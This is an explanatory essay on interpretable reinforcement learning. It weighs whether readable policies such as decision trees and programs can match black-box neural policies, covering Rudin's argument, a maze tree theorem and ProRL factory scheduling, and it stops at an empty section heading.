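# Structured, hybrid and black-box models in reinforcement learning: does equal performance show that decisions are easier to understand?

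## Policies, value functions and where structure can be put

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, without being shown the correct answers. Such agents play Go and video games at a very high level, and they control robots. Most of the strong ones choose their actions with a deep neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. Researchers call this a black-box model because a person cannot follow the calculations by reading them. This hardly matters in a video game, but when an agent will steer a car or suggest a drug dose, the people responsible for it usually want to see how it decides before they let it act.

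One response is to restrict the agent to a form that a person can read, such as a decision tree, a linear rule, a short program or a set of logical rules. This produces a structured model. A hybrid model uses both a structured part and a neural part to reach a decision. Designers of both kinds often report matched performance, meaning that their agent does as well as a black box on the same task. The claim that an agent performs as well is separate from the claim that its decisions are easier to understand, and distinguishing the two requires some definitions.

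### States, actions, return and value

In MountainCar, a standard small test task, a car stands in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The state is what the agent observes at each step, here the car's position and velocity. The actions are to push left, push right, or not push. The reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the flag, so a good agent gets there quickly.

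A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A deterministic policy has one action per state; a stochastic one assigns each action a probability, written π(a | s). An episode is one run of the task, and the return is the total reward that the policy collects in it, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17. With γ = 1, later rewards are not discounted, and a car that needs 120 steps has a return of −120.

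The starting position varies from episode to episode, and in many tasks the effects of an action vary too, so researchers compare policies by their expected return, which they estimate by averaging over many episodes. Value functions break this expectation down by where the agent stands:

V(s) = expected return from state s, if the agent follows the policy from there

Q(s, a) = expected return from state s, if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy

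Murphy illustrates Q with a corridor of five cells. The episode stops at either end, and only the bottom cell gives a reward, of 1. Suppose the agent starts in the middle cell, γ is 0.9, and the agent acts as well as possible after its first move. If it first moves down, it gets the reward on its second step, so Q is 0.9. If it first moves up, it needs two extra steps, so Q is 0.9³, or about 0.73. With γ = 1, both values are 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the direct route.

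Real agents seldom know these quantities, so they learn estimates of them. Some take the action with the highest estimated Q. Others learn a separate policy and use V only during training, to judge whether an action turned out better than expected.

### Ways of writing a policy down

A small neural policy for MountainCar might pass the two state features through two hidden layers of 64 units each to three outputs, one per action. Such a network has 4,547 adjustable numbers. Practically all of them contribute to every decision, and no single one corresponds to anything a driver would recognise.

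A linear rule scores each action by a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and picks the action with the highest score. For MountainCar, the rule consists of nine numbers.

A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests, each on a single feature. "If velocity is below zero, push left; otherwise push right" is a complete tree with one test. Where the best boundary between two actions runs diagonally across position and velocity, an ordinary tree has to approximate it by a staircase of small splits. An oblique tree avoids the staircase by testing a weighted sum at each node, for instance whether position plus 20 times velocity exceeds −0.7. It needs fewer nodes, but each node means less to a reader, since the sum is not a quantity anyone has a name for. (With only two actions, a linear rule is an oblique tree with one node.)

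Programs can also store intermediate results and remember earlier steps. For example, a program can keep pushing the car the same way until it stops, then reverse. Logical rules use named facts instead of numbers, such as "push left if the car is moving left and is not at the wall". They need a step that converts the numbers into facts, and the designer has to decide what happens when two rules apply at once.

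Researchers obtain readable policies by two routes. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 54 works that learn a readable policy from the outset, in forms such as hierarchical policies, rules, trees, graphs, equations and programs, and about 35 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque policy. Training the surrogate to imitate the actions of a trained neural policy is called distillation, and decision trees are the most common result. The route affects what a match can mean, because a distilled tree can be checked for agreement with the policy it imitates, while a tree learned from reward alone can be compared only on its return.

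### Where the structure sits

A designer can make parts of an agent other than its policy readable. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) divide the field into readable inputs, readable models of the environment and its rewards, and readable decision-making (policies or value functions). They recommend judging each component separately, because an agent can be transparent in one and opaque in another.

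Structured policies most often fail to be understandable because of their inputs. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distils policies for Atari video games into decision trees and two kinds of linear model. The raw input is a stack of four screen images of 84 by 84 pixels, more than 28,000 numbers, so a neural network first compresses it to 16 features, and the trees split on those. A person can follow a test such as "feature 7 is above 0.3" without knowing what feature 7 is. The framework also computes Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the features. These are a post-hoc explanation, meaning one that a separate method produces after training, and they still assign the credit to the same 16 network outputs. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), trees over relations between objects work only in symbolic domains, and have limited practical use until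 some method can extract readable relations from the raw data.

A designer can also put the structure in the value function by using a tree instead of a network to estimate Q. Each leaf then holds an expected return for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest return. Unlike a policy tree, this shows a reader how close the decision was, for example whether the returns were −95 and −97 or −95 and −180. However, it reduces everything that might happen afterwards to one number per action, without showing the reasons for that number. A readable V that is used only in training is even less useful, because the agent does not use it to make decisions once it is running.

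In a hybrid, structure can also be put in the gate, which sets how much each component counts in a given state. One agent in Saulières's survey, for example, uses a gating controller to combine several readable policies. The gate and the components can differ in readability. If a small tree selects between two neural networks, a person can see which network was used but learns nothing more about why it produced that action.

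### Equal return, close values, same actions

"Performs as well as" can refer to return, to values or to actions, and these come apart more easily than one might expect.

Two agents with equal return collect about the same reward on average, but they may do so in different ways. As Murphy notes, one problem can have several optimal policies, which by definition all share the same value functions. For example, if two equally short paths lead around a pond, one agent may always go left and the other always right. They choose opposite actions at the fork, but they have the same return and the same value at every point.

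To compare actions, researchers take a set of states and compute the action agreement, also called fidelity:

agreement = states in which both policies choose the same action ÷ all states compared

Qian and colleagues report this figure separately from return because a tree that earns the same return as a network by making different decisions doesn't explain the network. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) argue in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods for extracting a readable policy increased cumulative reward but ignored consistency with the original agent, so the extracted policy often failed to explain what the agent did. Their method includes a measure of agreement in the reward, and they test it in the strategy game StarCraft II.

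High agreement does not guarantee equal return either. Suppose a copy agrees with the original in 99 percent of states and an episode lasts 200 steps. If the disagreements occur independently, only about 13 percent of episodes contain none. Many disagreements will be harmless, but one wrong action can end the episode or lead the copy into states that the original never visited, which the comparison therefore left out. High agreement can also be trivial to achieve. In the maze game MsPacman, one of the neural policies that Qian and colleagues trained chose the same action at every step of its recorded play, so a rule that always outputs that action would agree with it perfectly.

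Closeness of values is the least reliable guide to behaviour. If a network estimates Q at 0.50 for left and 0.51 for right, a tree that is off by only 0.02 may reverse the choice. Conversely, a tree that overestimates every Q by 10 still picks the same actions. If two agents choose the same action in every state they can reach, their expected returns are also equal, but neither of the other two kinds of match guarantees another. Researchers can establish any of the three without anyone reading the policy.

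### Reading a policy by hand

The idea of a readable policy also needs a definition. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) is mainly about models that predict, not agents that act. It starts from a strict standard called simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. Lipton distinguishes two versions of this standard, one based on the computation behind a single output and the other on the total size of the model. In a full decision tree with ten levels of tests, a person can redo one decision with ten comparisons but has to take in 1,023 tests to read the whole tree.

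Lipton therefore holds that no family of models is inherently readable. A deep tree or a long list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and Glanois and colleagues accept the same point for reinforcement learning. Knowing that a model is a tree therefore tells us little about its readability unless we also know its size and inputs. Because studies with human readers are expensive, researchers often measure a proxy, such as the model's size or running time. These proxies correspond fairly directly to Lipton's two versions, but whether they track how well people understand the model is a separate question.

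In reinforcement learning, a decision often makes sense only as part of a sequence, a difficulty that neither version covers. A linear policy for MountainCar, which Kohler and colleagues (2025) printed in a large comparison of policies, is about as simple as a policy can be. It computes one score per action and chooses the action with the highest score. At position −0.5 the car is close to the bottom of the valley, and a negative velocity means that it is rolling left.

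| Position | Velocity | Score: push left | Score: no push | Score: push right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.53 | 0.44 | push right |
| −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.71 | −0.98 | 0.27 | push left |

A reader can redo these sums with a calculator. Because the rule is linear, the reader can also work out from the two rows that, at this position, the policy switches from right to left at a velocity of about −0.009. The policy easily passes both of Lipton's tests.

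Yet the sums do not explain why a car that has to get to the right should ever push left. The engine is weaker than gravity on the steep part of the hill, so the car can only get over by swinging back and forth. Pushing in the direction of motion adds energy to the swing and pushing against it removes energy, so a car that always pushes the way it is moving climbs a little higher each time. The weights contain none of this explanation, so someone who had memorized them could predict every action without knowing whether the policy would work with a stronger engine or a heavier car.

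Between velocity −0.009 and zero, the policy pushes right while the car is still rolling left. That may be a harmless side effect of drawing a straight boundary, it may help the car turn around sooner, or it may be a small mistake. A reader can spot this behaviour from the policy alone but can't tell which explanation is right. The one-test tree from earlier pushes left in that range, yet the two policies might still reach the flag in about the same number of steps.

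If a structured or hybrid agent earns the same return as a black box, its designers gave up no performance on that task by insisting on a readable form. Equal returns do not show that the agent's decisions are easier to understand, and running more episodes does not help. To find that out, somebody has to show people the policy and test what they can predict, explain or correct.

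## The case that readable policies need not cost performance

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that a readable model must perform worse than a black box, an assumption many engineers make. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, designers should build an interpretable model from the start instead of training a black box and explaining it afterwards. Her examples are predictive models, such as those that estimate whether the police will arrest a released prisoner again. She and two colleagues later worked on a version of the argument for reinforcement learning.

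### Rudin's argument

Rudin holds that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box's computation everywhere, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and its users don't know which cases those are.

Even full agreement would not be enough, because two models can reach the same outputs from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that their model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks this conclusion doesn't follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate the scores of one that uses only age and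 criminal history.

In reinforcement learning, this objection applies to a tree used to explain a neural policy, but not to a distilled tree that replaces the policy. The replacement tree picks the actions itself, so there is no separate computation that it could describe inaccurately. The question is then how much return is lost by replacing the neural policy.

Rudin's evidence that readable models often lose little performance comes mostly from tables of meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules, found a list of three. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list and COMPAS have similar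 error rates. COMPAS also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 percent of surveys with 130 entries will contain an error.

Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found problems in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Correcting these improved performance significantly.

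*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends always aiming for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box for high-stakes decisions. Rudin raises the possibility of a law against deploying black boxes for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She admits that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that some applications might need a black box, though she had not encountered such an application. The ethicist Alex London argues that medicine should instead put demonstrated accuracy first.

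Her position depends a good deal on how broadly she defines "interpretable". She counts any model whose form makes it useful to someone or fits what experts know about the domain, and says that no single definition fits all domains. For images, she offers a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as a bird's head with the head of a typical sparrow. These networks are about as accurate as the networks they were based on, but most of their computation is still an ordinary deep network that nobody could redo by hand. A broader definition makes it easier to find an interpretable model without losing performance, but readers can then infer less from the label "interpretable".

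### Why a simple model might be among the good ones

Rudin also argues that accurate simple models should exist in many fields, even if nature isn't simple. The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Rudin reasons that if there are very many good models, at least one is probably interpretable.

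Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. For a class of models F, they define

Rashomon set = all models f in F with error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ

where θ is the loss of accuracy that one is willing to accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls in this set. Suppose a class contains 100,000 models, of which 1 percent are good, and the simple ones lie scattered through it at random. Then 526 simple models are enough for a 99 percent chance that at least one is good. If only 0.1 percent of the class is good, it takes 5,156.

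Real simple models are not a random sample, as the authors point out, and they could all lie in a part of the model class where error is high. Their main existence theorem therefore makes two other assumptions instead of random sampling. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and models close to each other must have similar errors. If the Rashomon set is also large compared with the distance between complex models and their simple neighbours, it contains several simple models.

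Semenova and colleagues concede that most of these conditions are hard to verify, so they suggest checking whether several standard algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset. If they do, the Rashomon set may be large, and a readable model is worth searching for. On all 52 datasets they tried, allowing more complex models at first reduced the error, while the share of good models in the class grew or stayed about the same. Then the error levelled off and the share shrank. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that practitioners who suspect that their data is noisy can expect simpler models to do well, even without knowing how much noise there is.

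This argument is harder to make for policies. The theorem assumes data points drawn independently from a fixed source, but an agent's actions affect which states it sees next. Smoothness is also doubtful, because policies that almost always choose the same action can still earn very different returns. Finally, Rudin expects many good models partly because many models can fit a finite dataset about equally well. This reason is weaker for an agent trained in a simulator, which can collect as many episodes as its designers' computing budget allows.

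However, several ways of acting in a task may be equally good, and even policies that act identically can differ internally. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) trained many policies to imitate the same expert data and verified that they behaved identically, with the same probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The policies still differed in how much they relied on each feature. This extends Breiman's observation to agents and supports Rudin's point that matching behaviour doesn't reveal which features a model uses. But her argument also requires at least one of the equivalent policies to be simple, and even a large set might not contain one.

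### An optimal tree for every maze

In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove that a policy of restricted form exists for one family of tasks. An agent travels on a grid of whole-number points in d dimensions, and each step moves it one unit along one axis. The grid contains k box-shaped obstacles with sides parallel to the axes. The agent can move along their edges, but if it tries to enter one, it stays where it is. Every step incurs a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the goal, so an optimal policy takes a shortest path from any starting point.

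The theorem is that every such maze has an optimal policy in the form of a decision tree of depth O(log k + 2^d), meaning at most some constant times log k + 2^d. In two dimensions 2^d is always 4, so only the logarithm grows, and doubling the number of obstacles adds about two tests. The tree exactly matches the best possible return from every starting point, which is a much stronger result than matching an average over test episodes.

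The proof is easiest to follow in two dimensions. Vertical lines run through the left and right sides of every obstacle, horizontal lines run through the tops and bottoms, and one line of each kind runs through the goal, for at most 2k + 1 lines in each direction. Mansour and colleagues call the points where these lines cross "corners". The lines cut the plane into rectangles, each either completely inside an obstacle or free of obstacles, because obstacles begin and end only on lines. The agent can reach any corner of a free rectangle from any point inside it by moving first horizontally and then vertically.

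The main step is to show that the agent can leave each rectangle through a corner without lengthening its path. A path's length is the number of horizontal steps plus the number of vertical steps, so reordering the steps doesn't change it, and in a free rectangle no obstacle prevents the reordering. One can therefore take any shortest path and, working backwards from the goal, reorder its steps until it runs from corner to corner.

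A maze usually has many shortest paths, and some optimal policies would need a far deeper tree than others. The proof can use any optimal policy, so it uses one that is easy to write down.

What remains is a smaller decision problem. Its states are the corners, its actions are moves to a neighbouring corner, and the cost of a move is its length. The original grid is infinite, but there are at most (2k + 1)² corners, so a standard shortest-path method such as Dijkstra's algorithm can solve the problem. Write V′(c) for the resulting distance from corner c to the goal. For an agent at point s, the shortest distance to the goal is then

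V(s) = the smallest value of distance(s, c) + V′(c), over the corners c of the rectangle that contains s

(V is a cost here, so lower is better.) The tree computes this formula. It first finds the rectangle by binary search. It tests whether x is left or right of the middle vertical line, repeats this with the lines remaining on that side, and does the same for y. Three more tests find the best of the four corners, and the leaf holds the instruction to walk there.

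In the authors' example, the goal is at (0, 0). One obstacle fills the space between x = 3 and x = 6 and between y = −1 and y = 1, and the other the space between x = 1 and x = 3 and between y = −6 and y = −3. There are four vertical lines, at 0, 1, 3 and 6, and five horizontal ones, at −6, −3, −1, 0 and 1, which makes 20 corners. The agent starts at (2, −2). The search places x between 1 and 3, and y between −3 and −1, and the tree then compares the corners of that rectangle:

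| Corner | Steps from (2, −2) to the corner | Steps from the corner to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, −3) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (3, −3) | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The agent walks left to (1, −2) and up to (1, −1), then follows the solution of the smaller problem, for instance left to (0, −1) and up to (0, 0). This takes four steps, the fewest possible, since the goal is two columns and two rows from the start.

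### How readable the maze tree is

Mansour and colleagues measure a policy's complexity by the depth of its tree, and they let each node test a linear function of the state. In two dimensions this makes little difference. The search for the rectangle tests one coordinate at a time, and comparing neighbouring corners also requires a test on only one coordinate. In the example, (1, −1) beats (3, −1) whenever x is at most 3, which is true throughout the rectangle, so the tree doesn't need that test. Comparing opposite corners gives a test on x + y or x − y, which a reader can picture as a diagonal line.

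More dimensions make the tree much harder to use, because a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. The paper suggests that drug dosing in intensive care resembles a maze, with dose limits as the obstacles. If each of ten drugs took one dimension, a doctor checking a single decision might have to compare 1,024 corners. The paper gives a way to reduce this number when the starting state has few non-zero coordinates. For a patient who starts on only two of the ten drugs, it would fall from 1,024 to 4.

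A shallow tree can also be very large. With 100 obstacles in the plane, there are up to 201 lines in each direction, so the tree needs about 19 tests for a decision but must distinguish more than 40,000 rectangles. A person could redo any one decision in a minute or two but could not read the whole policy. The theorem limits the effort needed to simulate a single output, in Lipton's sense, but the model's total size can still grow roughly with the square of k.

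The reader also cannot check the distances V′(c) from the tree alone. The tree contains the number 2 for one corner and 4 for another, but the routes behind these numbers are in a separate shortest-path calculation. Kohler and colleagues, who published the linear MountainCar policy, ask how one knows that such trees are interpretable.

I think the best reply starts from Rudin's view that interpretability depends on the domain. In a maze, x and y are positions that anyone can point to, and people give directions like "walk to that corner, then to the next". A reader could ignore the tree and look at a map with an arrow at each of the 20 corners, which shows the whole policy for the example. But then the policy is easy to understand because of the map, not the tree. The reply also relies on a judgement about what people find easy, which a proof about depth cannot justify. The theorem does show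 that restricting the policy to trees of this depth does not reduce the return.

The authors don't claim that the result extends to every task. They prove that it still holds under one kind of randomness, in which every move fails with the same fixed probability and leaves the agent in place, but they don't settle whether it holds under other kinds. For Go, chess and Atari games, they say it is unknown how much performance an interpretable policy must give up, because strong black-box policies exist and good interpretable ones may too, but nobody has found them. An existence proof for mazes gives little help in finding a small tree for another task, where distillation has had mixed results.

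### ProRL and factory scheduling

*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) claims equal performance on a practical problem, job shop scheduling, using a method called ProRL. A job shop has several machines and several jobs. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a known time. A machine can handle only one operation at once. The aim is to finish the last job as early as possible.

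The agent doesn't assign operations directly. At each step it picks one of five dispatching rules that factories already use, such as "shortest next operation first". It bases this choice on five summary numbers:

- LD, the difference in load between machines
- AM, the share of machines that are available
- AO, the share of operations that are available
- JD, the difference in remaining time between jobs
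- ST, the spread in length of the operations still to schedule

A ProRL program is either a single dispatching rule or an if-else statement with a smaller program in each branch. Each condition tests whether a weighted sum of the five numbers is positive, so the program is an oblique tree with dispatching rules at its leaves. The authors limit its depth to 4 because people find large programs hard to understand. One program that ProRL found is:

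- If 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0, pick the job with the most work remaining.
- Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0, pick the job with the fewest operations remaining.
- Otherwise, pick the job with the shortest next operation.

Suppose LD is 0.4, AM 0.5, AO 0.3, JD 0.5 and ST 0.8. The first sum is −0.64 and the second is 0.21, so the agent picks the job with the fewest operations remaining. If ST were 0.4, the first sum would be 0.10 and the agent would pick the job with the most work remaining.

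To find such programs, ProRL makes random changes to the structure of its current program, for example by swapping one dispatching rule for another. It then tunes the weights of each variant with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose which values to try next. The best program becomes the starting point for the next round. ProRL never imitates a neural policy, so the program's performance doesn't depend on having a good one to copy.

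Hu and colleagues compare it with the five dispatching rules and with a neural agent that chooses among the same rules using the same five numbers. They also list published results for neural methods that build or improve schedules directly. The figures below give the percentage by which the finishing time exceeds the best known, for four sets of problems from a standard benchmark.

| Jobs × machines | Best dispatching rule | Neural agent choosing rules | ProRL | Best direct neural method |
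|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.71 | 16.96 | 9.14 | 6.50 |
| 30 × 20 | 23.44 | 20.83 | 14.87 | 12.70 |
| 50 × 15 | 15.48 | 13.95 | 5.81 | 2.70 |
| 100 × 20 | 7.74 | 7.06 | 1.02 | 1.70 |

ProRL beats the neural agent that chooses rules on all 16 sets in the two main benchmarks, and still does so when it trains for only 100 episodes and the neural agent trains for 10,000. But on 13 of the 16 sets, at least one direct neural method does better than ProRL. So whether ProRL matches black-box performance depends on which black-box method it is compared with. The direct methods often sample or improve many schedules for each problem and usually need stronger hardware, so someone with a small computer might still reasonably prefer ProRL.

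The program's win over the neural agent is also weaker evidence about readable policies than it looks. Both agents had the same inputs and the same choices, and a large enough network could approximate the program closely. The network did worse because its training failed to find good weights. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which arrives only when the schedule is complete and which their search handles better. A fairer comparison of programs and networks would use a similar search to find the network's weights.

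A bigger limitation is that the researchers trained both agents separately on each scheduling problem and then scored them on that same problem. The results therefore don't show whether a program ProRL learned for a factory's Monday jobs would also work on Tuesday's. That is acceptable if the aim is a good schedule for Monday, but much of the appeal of a readable rule is that people can learn it and use it again.

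The paper also proves that the best program's shortfall in value is at most (L_V + L_Q) / (1 − γ) · c^d, where d is the depth of the program, c is the factor by which each test shrinks the region of states being considered, and L_V and L_Q limit how fast the optimal values can change between states. The bound gets smaller as programs get deeper. With γ = 0.99, the setting of the paper's neural agent, and a generous c of one half, a depth of 4 allows a shortfall of 6.25 · (L_V + L_Q). That is more than six times the largest possible difference in V between any two states, so the bound guarantees nothing useful at this depth, and the case for small programs has to rest on the experiments.

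Hu and colleagues did not test the programs on people, though they describe such studies as a valuable next step. Instead, they asked ChatGPT-4.1 to explain the program above. It answered that the agent favours the job with the most work remaining when many operations are available and "resources are balanced". The part about balance is backwards. The paper calls LD "machine load balance", but its formula gives zero when the machines are equally loaded and rises as their loads diverge. Because LD has a positive weight in the first condition, an uneven load makes this choice more likely. A reader who relied on the name would make the same mistake, even in a three-line program.

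Language models can also help to write policies. InnateCoder (Moraes and colleagues, 2025) uses foundation models, the large pretrained models behind chatbots, to learn reusable pieces of program for an agent. Hu and colleagues list it among methods with promising results on Karel, a simple grid world in which a robot follows short programs. Code from a language model will probably have familiar variable names and comments, which make it pleasant to read, but as with LD, a reader still has to check that each name describes what the code computes.

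## The case for putting performance first

An engineer who prefers neural policies can accept both the maze theorem and the scheduling results, because neither guarantees that a new task has a good readable policy or that anyone will find it. The engineer may already have a neural policy that works, and can test and study it as it is.

### What a restriction can and cannot improve

Limiting policies to a readable form can never raise the best return that is possible in a task:

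best return among readable policies ≤ best return among all policies

The best readable policy can't outperform the best policy in the larger set, because that set includes every readable policy. The two perform equally well in Mansour and colleagues' mazes, but for most tasks nobody knows how much their performance differs. ProRL's wins over a neural agent don't contradict this, since better training could have improved the network.

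A restriction can still help an agent get closer to the ceiling when data is limited. Suppose a designer picks whichever candidate policy scores highest in a short test. One candidate has an expected return of 110, the others all have 100, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The best candidate scores highest about two times in three when there are ten candidates, but only about one time in eight when there are 1,000, because some of the 999 weaker ones score higher by chance. Cutting the candidates from 1,000 to ten therefore makes the designer much more likely to pick the best policy, provided that it is among the ten.

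The designer usually can't know whether it is. The restriction also doesn't have to make the policy readable, since penalizing large weights in a network narrows the choice too. More data removes the advantage. With a hundred times as many test episodes, the standard error falls to 0.5, and the best policy almost always wins, even against 999 others. The benefit therefore matters most where episodes are hard to collect, and much less in a fast simulator.

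### Why good trees are hard to find

Neural networks learn in small steps. The training algorithm calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect performance, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it. In a decision tree, a test on position can't be changed gradually into a test on velocity.

Trying every tree soon becomes impossible as trees get deeper. Suppose that in MountainCar each test can only check whether position or velocity is in the lower half of its remaining range. There are 21 trees that use at most one test per decision, 885 that use at most two, about 1.6 million that use at most three, and about 4.9 trillion that use at most four.

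Distillation avoids this search by copying a trained network. The best-known method is VIPER, which concentrates on the states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. But distillation optimizes the tree for imitation, and Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) point out in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* that the best tree for a task may differ substantially from the tree that best imitates a neural expert. If the network's strategy is too intricate for a small tree to copy fully, a partial copy may be worse than a simpler strategy that the network never used.

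*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) proposes training a decision tree directly for return, using the same algorithms that train neural networks. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards.) A tree reaches its decision by asking questions about the state, so the method treats each question as an action that carries a reward penalty.

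They add two numbers to the state for every feature, a lower bound l and an upper bound h, which record what the agent has found out so far. At each step the agent can do one of two things:

- It can ask whether a feature is at most some threshold t. The task stands still, and the agent receives a fixed penalty, written ζ. If the answer is yes, h becomes t. If it is no, l becomes t.
- It can take an ordinary action. The agent receives the usual reward, the task moves on, and all the bounds return to their widest values.

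The policy receives only the bounds. If it also received the features, it would gain nothing by incurring the penalty for questions, and its rule for choosing actions could be as complicated as any network's.

MountainCar with velocity as its only feature shows how this works. Velocity lies between −0.07 and 0.07, and suppose that a question costs 0.1. A trained policy might act as follows:

| True velocity (hidden) | Bounds that the policy sees | Action | Reward |
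|---|---|---|---|
| −0.020 | −0.07 to 0.07 | ask whether velocity is at most 0 | −0.1 |
| −0.020 | −0.07 to 0 | push left | −1 |
| −0.021 | −0.07 to 0.07 | ask whether velocity is at most 0 | −0.1 |
| −0.021 | −0.07 to 0 | push left | −1 |
| 0.004 (some steps later) | −0.07 to 0.07 | ask whether velocity is at most 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.004 | 0 to 0.07 | push right | −1 |

Extracting the tree means starting from the widest bounds and following the policy through every possible answer. Here the policy's first action is a question, which becomes the test at the top of the tree. A yes leads to "push left" and a no leads to "push right". This is the one-test tree from the first section, except that a car standing still now pushes left. The tree is an exact copy of the trained policy, even if a neural network chose the questions.

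The penalty determines how large a tree is worth having. If this policy reaches the flag after 120 pushes, its undiscounted return is −132, including −12 for questions. A policy that asks two questions before every push loses 1.2 per push, so it does better only if it reaches the flag in fewer than 110 pushes. A policy that asks no questions would have to push the same way every time and would never get up the hill.

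Topin and colleagues tested the method on a one-feature task of their own, PotholeWorld. The agent drives 50 units along a road with three lanes and knows only how far it has come. The first lane pays 10 percent less per unit, and each pothole in the other two costs 5. The highest possible return is 50. These are averages over 50 trials:

| How the tree was trained | Return | Depth |
|---|---|---|
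| VIPER, imitating a deep Q-network | 46.30 | 6.00 |
| VIPER, imitating a policy computed by backward induction | 46.31 | 9.18 |
| Paid questions, nearest-neighbour learner | 49.18 | 9.74 |
| Paid questions, deep Q-network | 46.92 | 5.36 |
| Paid questions, PPO (a neural method that adjusts the policy directly) | 45.39 | 1.04 |

The best result comes from penalizing questions with the one learner that uses stored examples instead of a neural network, but its trees are almost ten levels deep. The PPO trees are tiny, but an agent that stays in the first lane and asks no questions already earns about 45. On a second task, which requires assembling items in the right order, penalizing questions gave nearly the same return as VIPER, with trees about four levels deep compared with VIPER's six.

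### What later studies found about training with paid questions

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) found early problems with PPO in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*. They tested the neural version of the method on seven tiny tasks, in each of which the agent had to sort 16 data points into two classes. A tree with two levels of tests could do this perfectly, but the networks did not find it consistently, and PPO often ended up with a tree with no tests. Early in training, testing looks worse than guessing immediately, because the agent doesn't yet know how to use the result. With exact tables in place of both networks, the method found the best tree consistently.

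Their 2026 study used a task in which actions have consequences, a square of four cells with the goal at the bottom right. A decision tree can solve it with one test, which checks whether the agent is in the left column. If so, the agent goes right, and otherwise it goes down. Tests earned a small reward here, because with a penalty the best tree would have had none. Across 100 values of that reward and 100 runs for each, the most common outcome was again a tree without tests. The researchers then fixed the reward and tried many settings of the learning algorithms. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, found the best tree in 3 percent of runs. When it was given the agent's cell as input, it solved the task in 50 percent. That is still a low rate for four cells, so many of the settings must have been bad, but the large gap between the two rates still needs explaining.

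Kohler and colleagues attribute the gap to the hidden features. In the MountainCar example, the policy receives the same wide bounds before every question, whether the car is rolling left or right. The expected return from those bounds depends on how often each case occurs, which changes whenever the policy changes. Improving the policy for one hidden state can therefore spoil the estimate for another. Finding the best policy of this type is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all large cases. When the researchers removed this difficulty by testing problems where actions did not affect what came next, the same algorithms reliably found the best tree.

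They conclude that researchers should focus on imitation, or on trees whose shape the designer fixes in advance so that their contents can be adjusted in small steps. A fixed tree that is too small may not express a good policy, and one that is too large needs pruning afterwards. Others are still working on direct search. *SPOT* (2025) cites evidence that optimizing a tree directly can beat imitation when a tree of limited depth is optimal for the task. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) replaces small-step methods with repeated rounds of evaluating and improving a policy that depends only on the current observation, which is the type that paid questions require. It reports much better efficiency on its target problems.

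These failures involve only one search method, and ProRL found good scheduling programs with another. But the failures still weaken a step in Rudin's argument. She expects that a good readable model often exists. One certainly exists for the four-cell grid, but standard algorithms nearly always missed it. A team with a working network and a deadline could reasonably decide not to keep looking for a readable model.

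### London's argument from medicine

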